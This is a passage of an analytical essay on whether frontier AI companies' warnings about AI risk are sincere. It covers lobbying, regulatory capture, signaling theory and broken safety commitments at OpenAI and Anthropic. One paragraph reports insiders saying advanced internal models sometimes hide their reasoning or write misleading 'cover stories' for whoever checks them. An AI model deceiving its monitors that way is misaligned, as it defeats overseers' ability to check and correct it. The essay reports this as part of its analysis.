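A company could also use safety to avoid regulation without frightening anybody. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between using technology to get around an existing law, as file-sharing networks did with copyright, and trying to shape future law, usually by lobbying. They argue that companies can also use safety techniques to shape future law.

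Their best example is evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough for the public to trust but too new to base laws on. Further research then makes the companies' voluntary system look more scientific, so a binding law seems less urgent. In a 2023 comment to the US government, OpenAI called the testing of AI risks "nascent". The next year, Amodei wrote to California that the youth of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

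These quotations fit the theory, but they also fit an honest belief that the tests weren't good enough yet. Yew and Judge say only that the techniques can serve both purposes, not that they fail to protect people. One way to tell the difference is to see whether a company's position changes as the science matures. Amodei's had changed by 2026, when he was asking for binding legislation.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) worries about the opposite outcome, in which powerful organizations use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, sets out the injustices that would follow and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. That potential is a good reason to read bills carefully, but it isn't evidence that capture has occurred.

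Regulators may also come to depend on companies for facts. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one form of this by extracting the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and law. So companies don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with technical material in public comments, though the study doesn't cover private meetings.

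### OpenAI and the license

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman proposed to the Senate a new agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. Of all the statements by AI executives, this one best supports the first accusation, because in Stigler's example the Civil Aeronautics Board used exactly this kind of permission to keep out new airlines.

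But Altman also told the senators that no new law should stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models" and researchers working on a small scale. The license he proposed would have applied first to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It could still have protected them from competition if a start-up close to the frontier had to wait a year for permission.

In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for less regulation. The EU's AI Act imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which *TIME* published in June 2023, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as lobbying to weaken the law. OpenAI had a reasonable point, since the same model can screen job applicants or write poems. The final law didn't treat every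 general-purpose model as high-risk, but it created separate duties for the companies that make them.

By May 2025 Altman had turned against licensing. He told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Earlier that year DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap model with open weights, so a company that wanted licenses to hold back competitors had more reason to ask for them than in 2023. OpenAI instead opposed them, and that year it also asked the Trump administration to protect developers from a patchwork of state laws.

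The second accusation explains this record better. Endorsing a license carried little risk in 2023, when Congress was nowhere near creating one, and OpenAI tended to object when a specific law came close. Altman may also have changed his mind about China. In either case, the call for licensing didn't produce a license, and it is hard to see what rule OpenAI gained from it.

### Anthropic and the California bills

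California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024, forced the companies to take a position on a law that might pass. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans, and the state could have sued a company whose model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI.

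Anthropic first asked California to hold companies responsible after a disaster instead of enforcing detailed standards beforehand, and to drop a proposed new agency from the bill. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The changes Anthropic requested are more informative than any speech about safety. It asked for a lighter bill, which would have eased the requirements on every company covered, including Anthropic. A company trying to burden its competitors would have asked for a tougher bill, or one that covered more of the industry. The request fits the second accusation, but Anthropic's qualified support for the amended bill does not, because the bill was still stricter than having no law and Anthropic's main competitors were working to defeat it.

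Developers of open models had the best grounds for complaint. An early version of the bill required a company to be able to shut down its model completely. A company can easily do this while the model stays on its servers, but cannot once other people have downloaded it. This requirement is the kind of standard Salop and Scheffman had in mind. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, then limited it to copies the developer controlled.

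Companies can also capture regulation by winning exemptions. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Google had asked for one in the EU's law, and the final text contains one. The definition of "open source" is vague enough that companies can apply it to models whose training data they keep secret. So Meta can see a barrier in a requirement that Anthropic considers basic safety, and each company's position suits the way it releases its models.

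A year later California passed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies. It also sets rules for reporting serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

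SB 53 comes close to what the former staffer described, because Anthropic already published a safety policy. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had published theirs too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over them. Small companies are exempt from the main duties, which puts SB 53 in the last row of the table, where the large developer bears the burden and gains nothing. The burden is small, though, since the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Supporting such a law is therefore weak evidence that a company is plotting against competitors, and only slightly stronger evidence that it is making a sacrifice.

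In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years, which would have spared Anthropic and other developers from state regulation. Anthropic opposed the plan, and Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Money on both sides

In the 2026 elections, money linked to OpenAI and Anthropic went to opposing sides. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and supported light national rules in place of state laws. Birhane and colleagues cite it as an effort to promote "industry-friendly policies". Meta set up its own political funds. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

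The newsletter *Transformer* judged after the November vote that industry groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, although AI didn't seem to have decided many races. A new Congress keener on regulation may suit Anthropic better than it suits the company's new shareholders.

Brockman was spending his own money, so his donations don't commit OpenAI, but they make it difficult to describe the companies that warn as a single lobby. His fund worked against any shared plan to get strict rules by warning, and the $20 million Anthropic paid worked against any shared plan to avoid them. Each company's behavior is easier to explain separately. OpenAI has usually preferred federal rules that leave it plenty of freedom, while Anthropic has supported moderate binding rules that it could easily comply with.

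### What the warnings have won

If warnings led to favourable rules, Anthropic should have the most favourable, because it has warned more than any other big developer. Instead, it has had trouble in Washington both when its warnings were believed and when they weren't. In June 2026, officials took the danger so seriously that Anthropic had to switch off its two strongest models, and in September the president called the warnings a hoax.

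Anthropic may have sought favourable rules and failed to get them, so none of this shows that it didn't want them. But the fourth premise is that the company gains, and so far its warnings have brought it few legal benefits. OpenAI has faced fairly light federal rules, but so has Meta, which didn't warn anyone.

The companies may have gained less visible benefits, such as invitations to advise ministers or a say in how governments test models. Wei and colleagues list status as a channel of influence, because officials more readily adopt the views of people they look up to. A chief executive who discusses human survival with a head of government probably has more status than one who discusses tax credits. To find out whether this matters, researchers would need published drafts of laws from before and after such meetings.

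### Permission to slow down together

The most valuable legal favor any of the companies has requested is a narrow antitrust waiver. Amodei asked the US government for it around the time of his September 2026 essay, so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. On September 18, six days after the essay, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

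The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Each company spends billions on new models mainly because the others do. If they all agreed to slow down, they could save much of that money while subscribers kept paying the same price for products that improved more slowly. An oil cartel that limits supply works in a similar way. A closer precedent in American antitrust law is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce smog. The carmakers, who settled, had called their arrangement cooperation on pollution research, so officials have reason to be careful when competitors ask to cooperate on safety.

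However, the plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. Rivals who say similar things publicly within hours of one another may have coordinated, or they may have responded separately to the same essay. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned publicly for laws against truckers.

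The law therefore gives an honest company a reason to seek regulation. Suppose Amodei truly wants everyone to slow down. A private deal with Altman and Hassabis could be a crime, and slowing down alone might only put their companies ahead. But he can legally ask Congress to slow all three companies. A company that wanted to weaken its competitors would make the same request, so critics can't infer much from Anthropic's preference for a law over a private agreement.

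The terms of a waiver would be more revealing. Letting companies share test results and warn one another about dangerous behavior would do little for their profits. If the waiver also let them agree on how fast to release new models, it could be worth billions, and the public would need an outsider at those talks to check that safety was the reason. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, who could use it to tell companies what they may discuss without letting them agree on the pace of releases.

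## What sincerity means and how to test for it

The fifth premise of the accusation is that a company warns because it gains from warning. Neither the company's profits nor the laws it supports can settle whether this is true. An executive can believe a warning and also use it to sell something, though people tend to argue as if only one of these were possible.

### Four states of mind

An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone might be

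- a committed believer, who thinks the warning is true and acts on it even at a cost,
- an opportunistic believer, who thinks it is true and also uses it, for instance to recruit staff or impress investors,
- a self-deceived believer, who thinks it is true because that is a convenient thing to think, or
- an indifferent speaker, who doesn't care whether it is true.

All three believers are sincere in the ordinary sense, because they say what they think. The fifth premise depends on what they would say if warnings brought them nothing. A committed believer would still warn, and so would an opportunistic one, though perhaps less often. An indifferent speaker would talk about something else. A self-deceived believer would never have formed the belief, so the gain explains that person's warning, even though he or she would honestly deny it.

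A developer could also be lying, by thinking AI is safe and saying the opposite. Altman's and Amodei's early worries about AI make lying a poor explanation of their general warnings, though it could still explain a claim about a particular model.

### Believing what suits you

Critics who suggest self-deception instead of calling someone a liar have a serious theory to draw on. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A conscious liar may show signs of lying, has to do extra mental work, and can expect harsher treatment if the lie comes out, while someone who believes the false story has none of these problems.

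Claims about evolution are hard to test, but experiments show that people who expect to persuade others start by persuading themselves. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave people a difficult mental task, then told half of them they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those people became more confident about their performance, even in private. The extra confidence also made people more persuasive, as the two explain in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found both effects, and noticed that people who planned to persuade others looked for information about themselves in ways likely to bring good news.

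The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from student debating. Organizers of international competitions assign each debater a side at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters just before they spoke and paid them for accurate answers. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, debaters had to estimate the chance that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. Debaters tended to believe factual claims that helped their side, and they became more confident that their side had the better case.

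Both effects were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, or about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. But they persisted after debaters had spent an hour listening to the other side, and also with a prize for accuracy of €50 instead of €5. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but just as overconfident about their side's case. The effects arose partly because debaters had spent their preparation time collecting arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this.

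Self-deception is a better explanation of an AI executive's offer to rescue people than of his warning. He has made the same case for years with billions of dollars at stake, and it plainly suits him to believe that the technology is coming anyway and that his own company is more careful than the others. It isn't obvious that believing that AI could cause extinction suits him. The evidence that warnings attract investors or win favorable laws is weak, and he could build AI with a clear conscience if he concluded that it was safe.

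### Not caring whether it is true

In *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it and says whatever serves the purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The speaker wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history. His claims may even be true, because bullshit is "phony" in the way a counterfeit is, even if the counterfeit is a perfect copy. An executive could talk about extinction with the same indifference to the truth, to seem like someone who thinks about the fate of humanity.

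Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't understand, which is common in public life. Speakers are tempted to bullshit about the probability of human extinction, since interviewers want a number and nobody has a reliable method of producing one. A rough guess isn't bullshit if the speaker is trying to get it right. One way to test this is to ask what evidence would raise or lower the number. A person who arrived at 10% by thinking about the problem should have an answer, and should have changed the figure at least once as AI improved.

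### One company, several states

Companies don't have minds, and the people in them disagree. A safety researcher may be a committed believer while the head of recruitment is an opportunistic believer and the advertising writer has never thought about the dangers.

An AI company's published safety policy proves only that its leaders agreed to publish it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey shows why a group's official position may differ from what it believes. On the usual view, a group can believe something that none of its members believes, as long as they jointly adopt it. Her example, in a post for Oxford University Press, is a lightly fictionalized Philip Morris, whose directors know that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. If they agree to deny this in public, the usual view implies that the company believes its own denial and so is not lying, although this is about as clear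 a case of a corporate lie as anyone could find.

An organization can also be hypocritical even if none of its members are. *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) describes a Swedish city whose voters wanted many new buildings when it could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians put a school at the top of a list of 44 projects. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last. The following year's budget included four other projects, and the city built one of them, a new town hall. The city had satisfied some groups with talk, others with decisions and one with a building. Brunsson says such inconsistencies arise easily when different departments do the talking, deciding and producing. At an AI company, the policy staff could warn of danger, the board could approve a cautious plan and the engineers could rush to finish the next model, all in good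 faith.

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examines why companies fail to carry out their own social responsibility policies. It compares 17 multinationals, matched by industry and size, and draws on 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners and regulators. Where outsiders couldn't see inside the company, the gap between policy and practice was deliberate and depended on what managers thought was in their interest. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, the gap arose because managers in different places improvised different responses. Both conditions apply to AI companies, since outsiders can't see much of what they do, and investors want speed while many employees want caution. A broken safety policy alone therefore doesn't show that anyone planned to break it.

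### Why words settle little

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant" (Aumann and Hart, 2003, *Long Cheap Talk*). Most warnings about AI come close to this. A speech about extinction commits the speaker to nothing and is just as easy to give if the speaker doesn't mean it.

Cheap talk can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much, using a model in which a sender knows the facts and a listener has to act on them. In a simple version with invented numbers, a company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100. The public knows only that every value is equally likely, and wants its alarm to match the danger. The company wants the public to be 10 points more alarmed than the danger warrants.

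1. If the public believed exact numbers, the company would add 10 to all of them.
2. The public can work this out, so it stops believing exact numbers.
3. The company can still say "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The public responds with the average for each range, which is 15 or 65.
4. A company that knows the danger is exactly 30 would like an alarm level of 40. Since 15 and 65 are equally far from 40, it gains nothing by switching words. Below 30 it prefers "low", and above 30 it prefers "high", so it tells the truth.

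This company can credibly use at most two words. If it wanted 25 or more extra points of alarm, even those would convey no information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a sender can reveal everything if it wants exactly what the listener wants, but can convey nothing if their interests are directly opposed. AI executives are somewhere in between, because they would die in a catastrophe too but also have products to sell. Listeners can reasonably take "the danger is high" seriously and ignore the difference between 10% and 25%.

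### What makes a signal informative

If a dishonest speaker can say the same things as an honest one, the honest speaker needs to do something that the dishonest one wouldn't. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this principle with hiring. In one example, some applicants are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each has. A unit of education costs the less able applicants 1 and the more able ones 0.5, because the more able find studying easier.

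Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able applicant who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they would do better to accept the lower wage of 1. A more able applicant would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the lower wage. Only the more able applicants get the education, so the employer can trust it as a signal. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work. If the requirement were 0.8, everyone would meet it and the employer would learn nothing.

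A burdensome signal is informative only if the burden is greater, relative to the potential gain, for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Even a perfectly informative signal can be wasteful, as in Spence's example, where education teaches nobody anything useful. Similarly, an AI company could prove its sincerity with a delay that made no one safer.

Suppose that delaying a model costs any company $1 billion in sales. A company that fears an accident values the added safety at $800 million, so its net cost is $200 million. A company that is only pretending to be afraid bears the full $1 billion. If a reputation for caution is worth $500 million, only the frightened company will delay. But if customers and officials reward caution enough to make the reputation worth $1.5 billion, both companies will delay, and observers can no longer use the delay to tell them apart. Praise for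 safety measures can therefore make them weaker evidence of sincerity, though they may still be worth having.

In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied four kinds of costly signal to AI. A developer can publicly commit to testing its models, so that backing out would be embarrassing. It can sink money into testing facilities. It can agree to continuing costs, such as years of verification. Or it can take on a cost that it may recover later, such as investing in interpretable models. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found in experiments that all four could make a sender more credible when the costs were high. Costs that the sender could recover also worked when they were low, so a sender may be able to look sincere without spending much.

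How credible a signal seems also depends on the observer's existing views. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested costly signals of resolve on members of Israel's parliament. The signals worked, but how credible the politicians found them varied with their outlook on foreign policy. People who already distrust AI companies will probably see a delay as weaker evidence of sincerity than people who admire them will.

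### Seven tests, and how to cheat on them

The first thing to check is whether the company has given up revenue, computing power or a lead over its rivals, since an insincere company would rather avoid such sacrifices. The easiest way to fake a sacrifice is to relabel a loss the company would have taken anyway. For example, if a model isn't ready, its maker can call the delay a safety measure. Observers should ask what the company would have done otherwise, and whether it later recovered what it gave up.

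One test of sincerity is whether a speaker gives different audiences the same message. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Altman's 2015 blog post about superhuman AI with the concerns he listed before Congress in 2023, which were privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later. Leaving extinction off the list he gave Congress counts against his being a committed believer, but it also counts against the theory that he was using extinction to frighten politicians. A disciplined company can pass this test without being sincere by giving everyone the same script. Private messages that come out in lawsuits are harder to script, although executives who expect to be sued may write their emails with a judge in mind.

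Timing is the weakest test of sincerity, except when a speaker keeps warning after it has clearly begun to hurt them. A warning looks worse just before a share offering than when the speaker has nothing to sell, but AI companies are nearly always about to sell something. If a company raises money every 26 weeks, and critics suspect any warning made in the six weeks before or after a deal, then a company that warned at random would look suspicious 46% of the time (12 weeks in every 26). A strategic company could also warn all year round so that no single warning stood out.

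Claims that others can check are much better evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, which listeners cannot verify, with models in which they can, so that the speaker can withhold information but not lie. "Our next model will be dangerous" is cheap talk, but another laboratory can test the claim "Our model completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts." *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outside reader can trace a safety claim back to a measurement and forward to the safeguards and the remaining risk. A company can still mislead without lying by publishing only the tests that suit it. The remedy is to have it announce its tests before running them, so that others notice if a result is missing.

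An honest company has good reason to let outsiders in, because it has the most to gain from being believed. Crilly and colleagues point out that managers who see an opportunity in keeping their promises may want outsiders to see more. But a strategic company can let in a friendly evaluator for a week, show them an early version of the model and keep a veto over the report. So it matters who chose the evaluators, what they could look at and whether they can publish criticism without permission.

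Employees know more about a company than outsiders do, so how it treats their dissent is a test of its sincerity. If critics are right that danger sells, a company loses little by tolerating an employee who says its models are terrifyingly powerful. An employee who says that managers rushed a safety test is much less useful for marketing. A company that celebrates employees who call its models powerful but gets rid of those who report rushed testing has failed the sincerity test, however open it looks. It could also sideline internal critics without firing them, by no longer inviting them to meetings, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

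The most informative test is what a company does when keeping a promise would require something it no longer wants to do. Until then, sincere and strategic companies behave identically. A strategic company can avoid the test by promising to stop at "unacceptable" risk and deciding for itself what is acceptable, or by rewriting the promise shortly before it would apply. A sincere company may also change a promise for good reasons. Those reasons are easier to believe if the company gave them before it needed the exception and replaced the old promise with one that is about as hard to keep.

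Some of these tests stop working as they become well known. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats a signal's meaning as emerging from how a community uses it. Publishing a safety policy set a company apart when few had one, but it no longer does now that all the leading developers have one.

### Adding up the evidence

No single test is decisive, so an observer has to combine them, and can do so by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose the observer starts by thinking a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic (odds of 1 to 1), where "strategic" means that it would say whatever was profitable. All the probabilities below are invented.

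| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Likelihood ratio | Odds of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.125 (53%) |
| Supports a binding law | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.25 (69%) |
| Accepts a costly delay | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 9 (90%) |
| Drops a promise once it binds | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 3.9 (79%) |

The warning that started the argument hardly changes the odds that the company is sincere, because a sincere company and a strategic one would both probably give it. The delay is the strongest evidence of sincerity because a sincere company, though it would delay less than half the time, would do so four times as often as a strategic one. The broken promise lowers the odds substantially, but not enough to cancel all the earlier evidence.

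Multiplying like this is valid only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Ten speeches with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise the odds to about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. But if all ten came from one decision by the communications department, they count as no more evidence than one speech, and the probability should stay at 53%.

The same problem affects the delay and the law. A strategic company that has decided to look responsible before selling shares might accept the delay and also support the law. Suppose that, among companies that support the law, half of the sincere ones and a quarter of the strategic ones would also accept the delay. The delay's ratio is then 2 instead of 4. The odds of sincerity reach only 4.5 before the broken promise is counted and fall to 1.9 after it, which is a probability of 66% instead of 79%.

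The table's larger flaw is that it has only two kinds of company, committed and purely strategic. Opportunistic and self-deceived believers are neither, because they mean what they say but tend to find good reasons for doing what benefits them. Suppose the observer adds this sincere but self-serving company as a third possibility, gives each kind a one-in-three chance at the start, and again treats the pieces of evidence as independent.

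| | Committed | Sincere but self-serving | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Supports a binding law | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Accepts a costly delay | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Drops a promise once it binds | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability after all four | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The company is now 90% likely to believe its own warning, higher than in the first table. But it is only 40% likely to be committed, and the chance that it will drop its next binding promise is about 49%, up from 38% when the observer considered only two kinds of company. The 90% is reassuring for someone deciding whether to believe the company's account of the danger, but a government deciding whether to rely on its promises should pay more attention to the 49%.

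## What companies and their staff did when safety had a price

Frontier AI developers have repeatedly had to choose between safety and something else they wanted, such as revenue or a lead over their rivals. These choices are better evidence of what they believe than their speeches are, although it is often hard to tell how much a developer gave up.

### What the founders wrote to each other

Years of emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders often discussed their fear of AI in private. They would have had little reason to do so if they had invented that fear for the public. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that someone other than Google should therefore develop it first. A month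 later he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote, for himself and Greg Brockman, that OpenAI wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the terms Musk was demanding could make him the dictator.

The emails are good evidence that the founders were worried, because people rarely wonder whether they can stop a technology they consider harmless. But the founders worried more about who would control powerful AI than about extinction.

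A private email can also be a sales pitch, and Altman was writing to Musk, a billionaire who already feared AI and whose money he wanted. Musk mentioned his stress while arguing that OpenAI should offer recruits more pay. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that sharing research was the right strategy for recruitment, at least for a while, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In his 2017 diary, which also came out in the lawsuit, Brockman wondered what would get him to $1 billion. The founders look most like opportunistic believers, who meant their warnings and also found them useful.

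According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world with the technology. Zuckerberg evidently expected talk of AI's dangers to be bad for business.

### What employees believe

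*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training of new models to stop. Researchers used to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out before acting. One reason for the fear is that, according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is checking.

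Some of the people who told Mills that their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to control also said that their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and that they feared the executives would choose profit over safety. A critic could say that a marketing department would welcome the first claim, but it would not want the complaints about executives published. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter, so the article doesn't establish how common these fears are.

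When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If the warnings were hype, one would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon had just accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, so he had no obvious reason to flatter its leaders. Sam Marks, another researcher at the company, told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

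Staff were also worried when the public warnings were at their mildest. In March 2024, when Altman sounded fairly cheerful, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies about the safety of their own work. The companies' public tone has changed with circumstances much more than their staff's fears have.

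### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. Researchers inside an AI company compete fiercely for computing power, and any that the safety team used could not go into the next product.

*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year into its four-year task.

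OpenAI's promise covered only a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if the company had kept its promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If the total doubled every year, the share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5% by July 2026.

OpenAI dismantled another such group in February 2026, a mission alignment team meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). OpenAI could say that other teams took over the earlier group's work, and a company may reorganize its safety research for good reasons. The 2023 pledge is the clearest case of a company making a specific, measurable safety promise and not keeping it. It shows that Altman's warnings had less influence on OpenAI's budget than its products did, though it doesn't show that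 he disbelieved the warnings.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a bigger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't put them in place in time, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping this promise.

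The first weakening came on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a model that would need the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. The change was small and arguably realistic, since such employees are very hard to guard against. But Anthropic relaxed the rule just before it would have applied, which is one of the easiest ways to avoid a test of sincerity.

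In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation.
- No company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report said that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

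Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but chose to admit the problem instead. It replaced the old commitments with regular risk reports, outside review of those reports in some circumstances, and goals it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared". *TIME* reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

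Anthropic published its reasons, and they are fairly good. But an executive told *TIME*, in a remark Semafor repeats, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that reason is harder to accept. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it would bind the company even if others carried on. The original policy did allow the company to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, but ordinary commercial rivalry was not such an emergency.

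Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race they now cite as an excuse. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. His criticism fits OpenAI, which opposed California's SB 1047, better than Anthropic, which gave the bill qualified support.

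Anthropic lists four versions of the new policy between February 24 and May 26, 2026, but it has kept at least one of the new promises early. It had given itself until January 1, 2027 to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished on October 6. Anthropic assessed its own work, and the goal was much easier to reconcile with commercial success than a pause would have been.

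Dropping the pause is evidence that Anthropic is not fully committed. It is weaker evidence that the company's warnings are insincere, because a company that feared its rivals would also be reluctant to stop while they continued.

### Promises across the industry

Google and xAI have had trouble keeping easier promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, both agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. xAI published only a draft by the agreed date, missed its own later deadline for the final version, and finished it in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report and published a short one weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitment. Writing a report costs a company of Google's size very little, so the delay suggests carelessness more than a hard choice between safety and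 profit.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked compliance more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scoring 16 companies on the eight commitments the White House had collected in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. OpenAI's broken promise on computing power did not affect its score because it was not one of the eight commitments.

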